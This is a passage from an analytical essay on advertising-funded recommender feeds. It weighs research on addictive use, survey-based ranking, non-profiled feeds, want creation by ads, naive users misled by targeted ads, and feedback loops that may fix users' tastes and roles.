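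Allcott and colleagues tried to allow for this by randomly varying how easily people could override their limits. Some could override them immediately, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others couldn't override them at all. A short wait leaves the decision with the user but gives the temptation time to fade. The researchers suggest a similar test for features such as autoplay, which would count as addictive, and not merely engaging, if people would choose in advance to do without them.

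### Surveys in the ranking formula

Some real ranking formulas include a term like "worthwhile" in the earlier example, based on surveys of users about particular posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys.

The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model explained only about 4% of the variation (0.2² = 0.04). The wording of the question also matters a great deal. Most people will agree that a post was "worth your time", so that question does a poor job of separating good posts from adequate ones. YouTube has offered answers ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to get a wider spread of responses.

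Even weak predictions of users' survey answers can improve a feed. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

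Facebook's experience suggests that quality scores, such as penalties for clickbait, might take time to show a benefit, as dropping tabloid videos did at YouTube. Facebook removed many of these scores from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

Changes to ranking have small effects on general satisfaction, and these are hard to detect. Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions" increased the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5%. People may judge Facebook mainly by things that ranking can't alter, such as which friends use it. Operators testing whether surveys help will probably learn more by asking users about particular posts or visits than about the service as a whole.

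### Controls that few people use

Operators can also let users adjust the feed themselves. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users touch these controls, apart from following accounts, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Defaults strongly affect what people choose, so low use doesn't necessarily mean that people are content with what they get. When Meta tested an option to hide like counts, 0.72% of people turned it on, but 35% left the counts hidden when Meta made that the default. In the phone experiment, nearly nine in ten people set limits when researchers walked them through it.

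The rare signals are still useful, because a model trained on them can improve the feed even for users who never give them. Facebook trained a model on posts that users had dismissed by clicking an "X" and added the model to its ranking system. Answers to the "worth your time" survey improved by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral posts became 8–10% less common.

Many people also find it hard to say what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. Some participants were then assigned to an interview with a chatbot, which asked what the feed was for and raised cases they had overlooked, such as how much sarcasm a humour feed should allow. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview, and 29% preferred the one built from their first description.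 People who revised their descriptions without an interview showed no such preference. Participants judged the feeds in a study, so it is unclear whether they would keep using them for months.

### Europe's feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, under Article 38, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. This version could, for example, show recent posts from accounts the user follows or whatever is popular in the user's country, but the platform doesn't have to make it the default.

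Cunningham and colleagues collected the closest evidence on how such a feed affects people, which comes from experiments with chronological feeds. In 2020, people who were switched to a largely chronological feed spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Twitter users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The switch also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, partly because the usual ranking includes quality scores that a chronological feed leaves out.

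The fall in time spent doesn't show whether people were better off. If self-control problems cause almost a third of use, a feed that cuts use by a fifth could be removing mostly unwanted time, or it could just be duller. The Twitter audit gives slight support to dullness as the explanation for the feed as a whole, and to unwanted time as the explanation for political content.

An operator can also move away from engagement ranking and still select which posts to show. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that played down toxic posts and extremely frequent posters. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. Article 38 doesn't require anything like this, because it specifies what data a feed must not use but sets no standard for the feed's quality.

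The experiments also assigned people to chronological feeds, whereas Europeans choose whether to switch. Those who switch probably have the most to gain, so the option could suit them well even if most people would dislike a chronological feed. But few people may switch. Twitter let users leave its engagement-ranked feed long before the EU rule applied, and researchers estimated in 2022 that between 1% and 10% had done so.

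## Consumer-making and the creation of wants

The fourth step of the case against advertising finance concerns consumer-making, which means creating or strengthening wants for things for sale. An ad can lead to a sale in several ways, some of which involve no new want.

Suppose a runner whose shoes have worn out sees an ad for a good pair at half price. The ad informs her, because she already needed shoes and now knows where to find them. A different ad might persuade her that one brand will make her faster, so that she pays more than she had planned. An ad for a watch that measures sleep creates a want when a man who has never thought about measuring his sleep sees it and then wants the watch.

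The line between creating a want and informing people about a product is blurred. If the man had slept badly for years, he learned from the ad about a new way to get something he already wanted. An ad for an unfamiliar product seems to create a want if one describes the want narrowly, as a want for a sleep-tracking watch, but seems to inform if one describes it broadly, as a want for better sleep. One can't determine from sales figures which description is right.

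### Galbraith's argument and Hayek's reply

Economists were arguing about created wants long before anyone built a feed. The best-known attack came from John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People defend the production of more goods on the ground that it satisfies urgent wants.
2. This defence works only if the wants arise independently of the production that satisfies them.
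3. As a society grows richer, production creates more and more of those wants. It does so passively, when people want what their neighbours have bought, and actively, through advertising and salesmanship.
4. A rich society therefore can't assume that producing more makes its members better off.

Galbraith supports the second premise with a story about demons. If demons gave a man a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware every morning, he would have good reason to go looking for those goods. But if he had bred the demons himself, and each purchase made them try harder, he might wonder whether he should get rid of some demons instead of buying more goods.

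For the third premise, Galbraith cites firms' spending on advertising, about $110 billion in 1987 according to a later edition. He adds that nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. The spending shows that firms expect advertising to pay, but it doesn't show how advertising works. Two detergent makers competing for the same customers could spend heavily without making anyone want more detergent.

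Friedrich Hayek answered Galbraith in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He accepts that most wants come from outside the person but denies that this makes them unimportant. He suggests that the only innate wants are probably those for food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest from one another. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and schools try to give children a taste for literature. Hayek argues that, by Galbraith's reasoning, the wish to read Jane Austen would be worth very little.

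Hayek also denies that producers can determine what people want. Each producer tries to, but competes with all the others and with the example of friends and neighbours, which Hayek thinks is much more powerful. He concedes that if a producer could decide what consumers will want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

The literature example refutes the idea that a want is worthless merely because someone else instilled it. It doesn't show that every learned want is equally worth satisfying, and Hayek himself allows that people are often persuaded to spend unwisely. Whether people are glad, on reflection, to have a want is a better test of its worth than where it came from. Most people who learned to love novels at school are glad they did, and would still be glad however much they knew about the teacher's methods. The man with the watch may be glad too, or he may wish he had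 never seen the ad.

Hayek's point about competition applies less neatly to a feed. Sellers still bid against each other for the same slots, so no single seller decides what a user will want. But their messages offset each other only on what to buy, because hardly anyone pays to tell people that last year's phone is good enough. Competition could therefore leave people free to choose among brands while still pushing them to buy something.

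### Audiences as a product for sale

Dallas Smythe (1977), in *Communications*, complained that Western Marxists treated the media mainly as a source of the ideology that holds capitalism together, and neglected the media's economic role. He argued that a commercial broadcaster's real product is its audience, which it gathers with programmes and sells to advertisers. He also held that viewers work for the advertisers by learning which brands to buy.

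Other Marxists disputed the details. Sut Jhally (1982), in *Probing the Blindspot*, argued that the idea of the audience as a commodity needed more theoretical work before anyone could defend it. One difficulty is that a broadcaster doesn't own its viewers, so it can only sell a chance to be seen by them.

Online contracts can be more specific. An operator that charges per view earns the same whether or not anyone buys, but one that charges per sale has a direct stake in purchases. Even then, it doesn't have to create any wants, because the easiest way to deliver buyers may be to find people who were going to buy anyway. *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026) describes a randomised field experiment in which ads worked best on people who were already likely to buy the product. Smythe's account of what the media sell can therefore be right even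 where advertising creates few new wants.

Santini (2018), in *Recommender systems as “tastemakers”*, applies the argument to recommender systems and writes of the "production of consumers". She focuses on cultural goods such as songs, films and books, which people can't fully judge until they have finished them. Sellers therefore depend on others, traditionally critics, radio stations and friends, to create belief in the goods' value beforehand. Following the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, she argues that a recommendation creates more belief when it appears disinterested than when it is openly commercial. Recommender systems seem both personal and impartial, and she suspects that only advice from people one knows has more influence.

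If Santini is right, organic recommendations may be better at consumer-making than ads, because people don't see them as ads. She cites a claim by CBS, which owned the music service Last.fm, that Last.fm's recommendations led to a 119% increase in sales of CDs and downloads on Amazon after the two companies became partners. CBS was describing its own product, and the figure doesn't show whether listeners bought more music overall or just switched shops. Santini presents the power of recommender systems as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

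### When people trust ads too much

An ad can also raise demand by making people overestimate how well a product suits them. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues model this economically in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (2025). In their model, a firm sells a product that suits only some people, and a platform shows the firm's ads to its users. Each person who sees an ad gets either a good signal, meaning the product looks right for them, or a bad one.

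Some good signals are false. Sophisticated users know how often this happens. Naive users underestimate it, perhaps because they don't realise how closely advertisers tailor ads to the people who see them. After a good signal, a user's belief that the product suits them should be:

belief = *qt* ÷ (*qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

Here *q* is the share of users whom the product suits, *t* is the chance that one of them gets a good signal, and *f* is the chance that anyone else does. Suppose the product suits 30% of users, all of them get a good signal, and 40% of the rest get a false one. Out of 100 users, 30 get a true good signal and 28 get a false one. A sophisticated user who gets a good signal puts the chance that the product suits them at 30 ÷ 58, or 52%. A naive user, who ignores the possibility of false signals, puts it at 100%.

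The remaining 42 users get a bad signal and correctly conclude that the product isn't for them. Averaged over all 100 people, sophisticated users' belief that the product suits them stays at 30%, where it was before the ad, while naive users' belief rises to 58%.

#### Why everyone pays more

An example with invented numbers shows how these beliefs affect prices. Demand takes the same straight-line form as in the model. Suppose each person buys 6 + (10 × belief) − price units a year, and each unit costs the firm $1 to make. Without ads, everyone's belief is 30%, so each person buys 9 − price units. The firm earns the most at a price of $5, when each person buys 4 units and the firm makes $16 profit per person.

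If the firm advertises only to sophisticated users, those with good signals buy more and those with bad signals buy less, and average demand stays at 9 − price. The users benefit from choosing better, but the firm gains nothing, so it has no reason to pay for the ads.

Now suppose that half of users are naive and only they see the ads. Average belief rises to 44% and average demand to 10.4 − price. The firm's best price is now $5.70, and its profit rises to about $22.10 per person. The naive users who got a false signal buy 10.3 units each, but would buy only 0.3 if they knew the truth.

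The table shows what the average person gains from the product after paying for it. It leaves out the time people spend watching ads.

| | Sophisticated user | Naive user |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees ads, price $5 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Everyone sees ads, price held at $5 | $11.30 | $4.50 |
| Only naive users see ads, price $5.70 | $5.40 | $1.90 |

In the second row, the same ads help people who read them correctly and hurt people who trust them too much. In the third row, sophisticated users also lose, although they have seen no ads and made no mistakes, because the firm charges everyone the same higher price.

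This is a kind of consumer-making that neither Galbraith nor Hayek discussed. The ads strengthen people's wants without changing their tastes. No producer determines what anyone wants, but the ads still do harm because the false signals lead people to buy things they would not want if they were better informed.

#### Why the platform gives naive users more ads

The platform can charge the firm for the extra profit from its ads. In the model, all of that profit comes from naive users, so the platform wants to show them as many ads as they will tolerate. They tolerate many because they overestimate how much they are learning. Sophisticated users also learn from ads, but they value that information less and prefer more entertainment.

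If the platform can offer only one plan, it must either charge everyone a subscription or run so many ads that sophisticated users leave. If it can offer several, it gives naive users a free plan full of ads and charges sophisticated users a fee. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the platform chooses heavy advertising when false signals are common enough, because ads increase demand most when they are most misleading.

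In this outcome, both groups are worse off than if the platform didn't exist. That result partly reflects an assumption that the platform can capture all the value of its entertainment, either through the fee or by adding ads until the free plan is barely worth using. Real users surely keep some of that value. But the model still includes a cost that the simulation of an ad-funded and a subscription-funded Facebook left out, the effect of ads on the price of shoes or face cream.

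Naive users are better protected when more users are sophisticated, because raising the product's price is then less profitable. Competition gives them only limited protection. Two firms selling identical products would normally undercut each other until they charged no more than their costs. Ads can prevent this by convincing some people that one product suits them and others that its rival does, which lets both firms charge more. Two competing platforms show fewer ads than a monopoly would, but Acemoglu and colleagues find that each still chooses the most misleading kind of ad available.

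All of this depends on naive users, and their number can't be inferred from the model. People may also learn from disappointing purchases. In an extended version of the model, a naive user becomes sophisticated after buying something that looked good but proved useless. Heavy advertising then reduces the number of naive users, which gives the platform a reason to advertise less.

In *Comment*, the political scientist Joshua Tucker raises two further doubts. He asks why more ads should inform people better than fewer if they all carry the same message. In the model, seeing an ad again adds nothing, but a higher ad load makes a user more likely to see it at least once. He also asks why sophisticated users would pay to avoid ads they can learn from. In the model, they pay because ads take time away from entertainment, but Tucker's question is fair for real services, where people who can easily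 ignore ads may see no reason to pay.

### What an ad tax would do

If a government could tell naive users from sophisticated ones, it would show the naive users no more ads than the sophisticated ones, and usually fewer. If it can't, offering a choice between a light plan and a heavy one won't work, because naive users would pick the heavy one. In the model, the best it can do is offer everyone a single plan, with an ad load between the two ideal levels.

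Acemoglu and colleagues work out how to reach that point. The government would tax advertising above the chosen level and subsidise both the product and free access to the platform, so that neither company overcharged. Tucker points out that voters are unlikely to welcome subsidies for large technology companies.

A flat tax on advertising revenue is simpler, and the researchers prove that it makes users better off if the rate is high enough. In the worked example, the ads raise the firm's profit by about $12.20 for each naive user, and the platform can charge the firm that much. Suppose a subscription would bring in $9 from each of those users. A 20% tax would leave the platform with $9.76 per naive user from advertising, so it would pay the tax and keep selling ads. A 30% tax would leave it with $8.54, so it would switch to subscriptions.

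A low tax might therefore raise money without changing what anyone sees. A high tax would also remove ads that help people, since the subscription plan in this example has no ads. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their policy analysis as qualitative and don't estimate what the rate should be.

### Comparing targeted ads with search results

Whether real ads mislead people or help them depends partly on what else those people could have bought. In *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022) had 487 Americans visit randomly chosen websites on their own computers and copy the links from three ads each. This produced 1,169 ads for physical products. Research assistants then found a competing product for each one in Google's unpaid search results. About a week or more later, participants rated the advertised products, the competing products and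 some random products from other people's ads.

The products from search were on average 10% cheaper than those in the ads. Since the products could differ in quality, the researchers also looked at 609 advertised items for which other shops sold the identical product. For these, the ad's price was 7.75% below the average price on the first page of search results, but 7.9% above the lowest. Clicking on the ad therefore saved shoppers money compared with picking a search result at random, but they would have saved more by comparing prices for a few minutes.

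The sellers were a bigger concern, because those behind the ads more often had an F from the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that grades how companies handle complaints. Their average customer review was also slightly lower, at 3.41 stars against 3.53. Participants still expected the advertised products to be higher quality, perhaps because they recognised more of the brands.

Targeted ads showed products that were more relevant than random ones, but no more relevant than those from search. In a second experiment, with 490 people, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2024) found in *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* that the advantage over random products disappeared once they accounted for which products participants had already searched for. They also estimated that people would be better off with the products from search than with those in the targeted ads.

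The result about earlier searches suggests that many of these ads responded to wants people already had instead of creating them. Participants also expressed little interest in buying anything they were shown, whether it came from an ad or not. But an advertiser can make money if one viewer in a thousand buys, so low average interest doesn't rule out strong effects on a few people.

The comparison with search is somewhat biased against the ads. Research assistants did the searching, and the estimate leaves out the time and effort a shopper would have needed. Someone who has never heard of a product can't search for it, and introducing people to such products is supposed to be one of advertising's main benefits. The experiments covered ads on ordinary websites, which participants visited on desktop computers. Facebook and Instagram have more information about their users and may match products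 to them better.

### Evidence that ads help people, and evidence of regret

Some people find ads useful. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, analysed an experiment on 3.3 million American users of a search engine, which made ads less prominent for some of them. Judging by their behaviour, users preferred the version with more prominent ads. Newer websites were also more likely to advertise, so the ads may have introduced people to businesses that the ordinary results had not yet picked up. The experiment is good evidence that ads can inform people, but weaker evidence about feeds, because people who type "running shoes" into a search engine have already said what they want.

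The experiment that swapped Facebook users' ads for other people's also suggests that targeting has some value to users. Smaller sellers benefit too. The vendors in the ads that Schnadower Mustri and colleagues collected were less familiar and had far fewer visitors than those in the search results, where large shops dominate.

When Apple began letting iPhone users refuse tracking across apps, advertisers had more trouble finding likely customers. Moradi and colleagues discuss research, cited by the French competition authority, that found the companies most dependent on Meta's ads lost 39.4% of their revenue, largely because they attracted fewer new customers. This is strong evidence that targeted ads bring customers to particular firms. But as Moradi and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how many firms depended so heavily on Meta, or whether their customers had been getting good products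 at fair prices.

The same review reports evidence that some of those purchases were mistakes. In a field experiment on ad blockers, people who installed one had fewer regrets about what they bought, while people who removed theirs became less satisfied with their recent purchases. Another group of researchers found that complaints of fraud fell substantially after Apple's change. Regret is a better measure than sales or clicks of whether people endorse a want on reflection, but it can't distinguish a want that an ad created from an existing want that the ad met with a poor product.

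Research on whether ads increase total spending is mixed. In an observational study that Schnadower Mustri and colleagues cite, people spent less after installing an ad blocker, and the drop was larger for brands new to them. This fits the idea that ads create wants, though people may install blockers when they have already decided to spend less. A laboratory experiment found that blocking ads made little difference to what people paid or how satisfied they were, but it used search ads without behavioural targeting.

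Researchers also haven't settled whether ads save people effort. *Advertising and the Cost of Search*, a registered research plan, proposes comparing people randomly assigned to different advertising conditions, including targeted ads and ads matched to the page. People who see ads should finish shopping sooner if the ads reduce their effort, but take longer and complete fewer of their planned purchases if the ads distract them.

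### Whether recommendations themselves raise buying

The best experimental evidence on recommendations concerns how much people say a product is worth to them. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* reports three controlled experiments with digital songs. In the first, researchers assigned recommendations to songs at random, and these affected how much participants were willing to pay even after the researchers allowed for differences in taste. The recommendations contained no information about whether a listener would enjoy a song, but participants gave weight to them anyway, much as Acemoglu's naive users trust a false signal.

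The same kind of influence can persist after people have tried a product. *Recommender Systems, Ground Truth, and Preference Pollution* (2022) uses the term "preference pollution" for when a recommendation affects the rating a person later gives. The system then learns from that rating as if it were an independent opinion, which can make its prediction look more accurate than it was. *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article drawing on research with songs, concludes that recommendations shape preferences as well as reflect them. It adds that good recommendations save people time and introduce them to things they would otherwise miss.

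How a service presents its recommendations seems to matter. In a related experiment, adding predicted ratings to a list of recommended items biased people's judgements, and the researchers suggested using plain lists to avoid this bias. Feeds usually show posts and videos without predicted ratings, so the results for songs may not apply to feeds.

A recommendation can also affect what people will pay for the product next to it. Goizueta Business School's *Why online recommendations make it easier to hit “buy”* describes research by Mingyue Zhang and Jesse Bockstedt, who found that the effect depends on the type of recommendation and how close the shopper is to buying.

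Bockstedt also mentions an often repeated estimate that attributes 35% of Amazon's sales to recommendations. Such figures usually overstate the effect. Suppose 100 people buy a camera, then click on a recommended memory card and buy that too. If 80 of them would have bought one anyway, the recommendation caused only 20 of the 100 sales attributed to it. Even those 20 buyers may be glad of the reminder, since a camera is of little use without a card.

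There is fair evidence that product recommendations can change what people will pay, and weaker evidence about how much more they buy as a result. The evidence is weaker still for the posts and videos in an ad-funded feed, because none of these experiments changed a feed's organic content, kept its ads the same and measured what people then bought.

Organic content could still affect buying indirectly. A feed that holds people longer shows them more ads, and what they watch helps the operator decide which ads to show. Organic content can also serve as advertising. Tucker notes that on services such as TikTok, the people who make the videos may also produce the goods for sale and create interest in them. A recommender system that promotes such a video because viewers enjoy it may also be promoting the goods, whether or not anyone has paid for the placement.

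## How repeated use can fix people in existing roles

The fifth step of the case against advertising finance is that recommender systems can fix people in roles, the kinds of person the systems treat them as. A system infers from a user's past behavior what kind of person they are, then recommends what suits that kind of person. Because the user can choose only among those recommendations, their next choices tend to confirm the inference. The user stays in the same role and never forms the preferences that would have needed other material.

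André, Carmon and colleagues (2017), in *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to saying that repeated use can fix people in existing roles. They point out that people's tastes and personalities keep changing through adulthood. They worry that an algorithm built to predict a person's current taste will encourage repetition and make chance discoveries rarer, so people change less than they otherwise would. They call their article a speculative review and don't measure the effect.

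*A New Algorithmic Identity* (Cheney-Lippold, 2011) describes how marketing and web analytics companies infer categories of identity from people's browsing. In an essay for The Society Pages, Robin James quotes its passage on "tethering the potential for alternative futures to our previous actions as users" and compares this to a credit history, where people who have missed payments are still allowed to borrow but pay more for the loan.

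The two accounts differ on how rigid a role is. André and colleagues fear that the algorithm keeps a person's taste from changing. Cheney-Lippold thinks the categories change, so that online "male" comes to mean whatever people classed as male do. James, who doesn't want children, got many ads for baby products because they suit other women of her age and background, and she used Facebook's feedback options to get rid of them. She argues that Facebook earns more by showing her ads for combat boots, which she might buy, than by holding her to a single idea of womanhood. A commercial system therefore has more reason to correct a role that fits someone badly than to recommend things outside one that fits well enough.

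### Three claims in one

Take a woman who watches cooking videos and whose feed consists mostly of cooking. The critique could mean any of three things about her:

- The system fails to discover a taste she already has. She loves astronomy, but the feed has never offered her any.
- The system fails to let a new taste develop. Astronomy leaves her cold today, but she would come to love it after a few good introductions.
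- The system changes her to fit the category. A steady supply of cooking makes her keener on it than she would have been, and her other interests fade.

A user with an undiscovered taste is missing out by her own present standards, and an operator can run trials to look for that taste. A taste that never developed leaves no trace in her behaviour, and she won't miss it. If the system has changed her, she may be content with the result. Each of these three claims is therefore harder to test than the one before, and the harm is harder to establish.

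### Why a system can miss a taste

Suppose a system shows a user one video per visit. It estimates that she will click on a cooking video 60% of the time and on an astronomy video 50% of the time. The cooking estimate is right, because it is based on hundreds of her own visits. The astronomy estimate is only an average for people with similar histories, and she would actually click 70% of the time. A system that always picks the higher estimate will show her cooking on every visit. She clicks 60% of the time, as expected, so nothing in the records suggests a mistake, and the system never collects the data that would correct the astronomy estimate.

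The system estimates that 20 trials of astronomy would bring 10 clicks, 2 fewer than cooking would. But her true click rate for astronomy is 0.70, so she would click on about 14 of the 20. If the trials reveal that rate, switching to astronomy gains 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 clicks per visit, or about 100 clicks over the next 1,000 visits.

If the system switches only when she clicks on at least 13 of the 20 trials, it will miss her interest about 23% of the time. Most users may also have no hidden love of astronomy. Suppose that the 50% average comes from two equally large groups, one that clicks on astronomy 70% of the time and one that clicks 30% of the time. The trials then lose an average of 2 clicks per person, but switching the people who reach 13 gains an average of about 38 clicks per person over the next 1,000 visits. The gain is larger because the trials last only 20 visits, while a successful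 switch brings extra clicks for 1,000.

Engineers call this exploration, which means showing items whose appeal to a user is uncertain, to learn about them or let a taste form. The simplest method reserves a fixed share of slots for random items. A more efficient one, Thompson sampling, explores less as data accumulates. It keeps a range of plausible click rates for each topic, draws one rate at random from each range, and shows the topic with the highest draw. After 1,000 showings, the draws for cooking stay close to 60%. If the system has no data on astronomy and treats any rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, astronomy gets the highest draw on about four visits in ten. If the user then ignores 14 out of 20 astronomy videos, that falls to less than one visit in a hundred.

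This example involves no advertiser. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023), in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, describe the same feedback loop on a platform that tries to make its recommendations as relevant as possible. Even assuming that users have settled preferences, they expect systematic biases, which the loop can amplify.

### A trial on Facebook Watch

Meta tested exploration on Facebook Watch, its video service. Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, give the example of someone who would enjoy basketball videos but has never seen one there, so the system has no data to learn from. Their method found creators connected to the ones a user already liked, removed any the user had engaged with before, and chose among the rest by Thompson sampling. These videos made up about 6% of what people saw.

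The researchers divided users into four groups for four weeks, which let them separate the cost of showing trial videos from the benefit of learning from them:

| Change | Engagement | Strong connections with creators |
|---|---|---|
| Show trial videos, but don't train on the results | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| Train on the results, but show these users no trial videos | +0.28% | no clear change |
| Do both | no clear change | +3.50% |

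A user has a "strong connection" with a creator if they engaged with that creator repeatedly within a set period. Showing trial videos had little effect on these connections unless the system could also use the results. Connections with creators who were new to the user, or whom the user had not engaged with for some time, rose by 0.85%.

This is fair evidence that people have tastes a system hasn't found, and that the operator can look for them without losing much. But the search started from creators the user already liked, so it seems better suited to finding related interests, such as basketball for a football fan, than unrelated ones, such as astronomy for a cook.

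### Simulated users whose tastes never change

A company can measure clicks, but it can't observe what a person truly prefers. In a simulation, the researcher sets the preferences and can check how well the recommendations serve them. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences. Each round added ten new items, and every user consumed one item they hadn't consumed before. Users had a good idea of what they would like, but they also favoured items near the top of the list of recommendations.

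The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender system with random recommendations and with an ideal system based on everyone's true preferences. They measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar other user. If two people have each watched 10 videos and 4 are the same, they have watched 16 different videos between them, so the overlap is 4 ÷ 16 = 25%. Some overlap is useful, since people with similar tastes should enjoy similar things, and the ideal system shows how much.

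When a system learned from users' behaviour only once, its users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the difference then faded. When it retrained after every round, on choices its own recommendations had influenced, the difference kept growing without making users better off. This happened with all four kinds of system. The users who lost the most value compared with the ideal also tended to be those whose behaviour had become most like that of their nearest match.

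The system treats a person with unusual tastes as a member of the nearest familiar type, or role, and the person's choices drift toward that type's. Preferences are fixed in the model, and the loss comes from the system misjudging these people and then training on the results. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that adjusting the training data for the influence of past recommendations could make users both better off and less alike, so some of the damage appears reparable.

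The simulation also makes everyone consume something in every round. Real users can close the app when their feed suits them badly, and a wise operator would treat that as a sign that the recommendations are poor.

### Tastes that need time to form

This kind of exploration can detect tastes that people already have, but it may stop too early to detect those that take time to develop. In a variation of the example, the cook has no interest in astronomy at first. She clicks on 30% of the first forty astronomy videos, and on 70% after that, once she can follow the presenters. A system that stops after twenty trials would record about 6 clicks and correctly classify her as someone who doesn't like astronomy. Forty trials would have produced 12 fewer clicks than cooking videos, but the next 1,000 visits would have produced 100 more. However, the system would have had to continue despite poor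 results, and for most people the results would have stayed poor.

Schools handle this by making pupils persist, but few people would accept that from an entertainment app. People can also choose to persist, though André and colleagues suspect that automated choice removes some of their chances to do so. They cite research on American voters who believed that a policy's content should matter more than the party behind it, but mostly followed the party. When researchers asked them to reflect on this belief, the voters gave more weight to content. An algorithm trained on their earlier votes would have kept recommending the party line.

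Live tests rarely distinguish tastes that a system found from tastes it helped to form. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024), which describes live tests on a content platform, defines user exploration as identifying unknown interests or introducing people to new ones. Both appear in the data as a click on something the person had not clicked on before. The evidence that systems can discover existing tastes is therefore much better than the evidence on whether they prevent new ones from forming.

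### Simulated users whose clicks change their tastes

Studying whether a recommender system changes people requires a model in which their preferences can change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) assumes that clicks themselves alter interest. In the simulation, a system shows a user 5 items out of 100 at each step. The user has a level of interest in each item, where 0 means a 50% chance of a click. For a typical self-reinforcing item, each click raises interest a little, and each time the item is shown without a click, interest falls by the same amount.

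A small advantage can then grow large. Suppose that interest in cooking starts at 1, which gives a 73% chance of a click, and that it rises by 0.01 after each click and falls by 0.01 after each showing without one. The average change per showing is 0.73 × 0.01 − 0.27 × 0.01, or about +0.005. As interest grows, clicks become more likely, so the average change grows too. If interest follows its average path, 500 showings raise the chance of a click to about 99%. Interest in an item that starts at −1 falls by the same amount.

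The researchers compared five ways of choosing items, including random selection, two methods of exploration, and a system that knew the user's interests perfectly. All except random selection soon narrowed both the items shown and the user's strongest interests to about five items. Random selection also pushed interests to extremes, though much more slowly. Adding a little randomness to the system with perfect knowledge sped up the drift, because it helped the system find the items whose appeal grew fastest, and only larger amounts slowed it down.

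Exploration helps when a person has a fixed taste that the system hasn't found. But if tastes grow stronger as the system caters to them, exploration may just find stronger tastes to reinforce. Jiang and colleagues found that the best protection against this was a steady supply of new items combined with continued random exploration, since it allows a system to limit how often it shows any one item.

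The narrowing depends heavily on the assumption that interest reinforces itself and nothing counteracts it. The simulated user never tires of bread videos and has no friends who suggest something else. Interest in one topic also doesn't affect interest in another. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real interests are hidden, so researchers would need a good substitute measure to check whether anyone's tastes behave this way. The model shows how a system could change people to fit a category, but not how often real systems do.

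### Ads that tell people who they are

There is some experimental evidence that people can take on a role that a system has assigned them. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) reports four studies of how people respond to ads chosen on the basis of their online behaviour. People who knew an ad was targeted in this way treated it as a label and adjusted their view of themselves to match it.

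The researchers explain in The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are, but can they change you too* that an ad for an environmentally friendly product made people feel "greener" if they believed it reflected their past behaviour. They became more interested in the product and in giving money to an environmental charity. An ad for a sophisticated restaurant made people feel more sophisticated. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* reports that targeting by age or sex isn't enough, because people don't see it as a judgement about what kind of consumer they are.

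The label also has to be plausible. Someone who searches for microwave dinners and fast food won't start to feel like a gourmet because of one restaurant ad. The effect strengthens a role that already fits to some degree, which is close to what the critics describe. It supports their argument less on a feed whose users don't think about why they see each ad, since people have to recognise the targeting before it can affect how they see themselves. The effect may also fade, so a person who feels greener after seeing one ad may not still feel that way a month later.

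### What advertising adds

These mechanisms would operate even on a service with no ads, but advertising could make them stronger because advertisers buy access to kinds of people. Cheney-Lippold argues in *We Are Data* that companies make people's identities useful to someone else. According to a review published by LSE, companies sort people into what he calls "measurable types", such as "white hippy", and then show them matching ads. A role sells better if it is stable. For example, a tent maker planning a campaign in April needs the people classed as campers to still be campers in May.

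A critique published by Systemic Justice argues that people who fit no fixed category are harder to target with advertising. For example, advertisers use gender to predict what people intend to buy, which works less well for users who identify as neither male nor female. This gives companies a reason to want clear categories, but it doesn't show that they alter recommendations to keep people in them.

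Advertisers also have reasons to look for changes in people's lives. In 2012 the American retailer Target worked out from a young woman's purchases that she was pregnant before she had told her father. According to The Conversation, its model used purchases such as multivitamins, lotion and cotton balls. Large ad models such as Meta's learn from long histories of individual behaviour, so they may depend less on named categories of people than older methods did.

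The system may be biased towards detecting changes that lead people to buy things. If the cook takes up astronomy, she may buy a telescope, and if she has a baby, she will need a pram. If she starts taking walks in the local park, she may buy nothing. A company funded by ads has a good reason to detect the first two changes and hardly any reason to detect the third.

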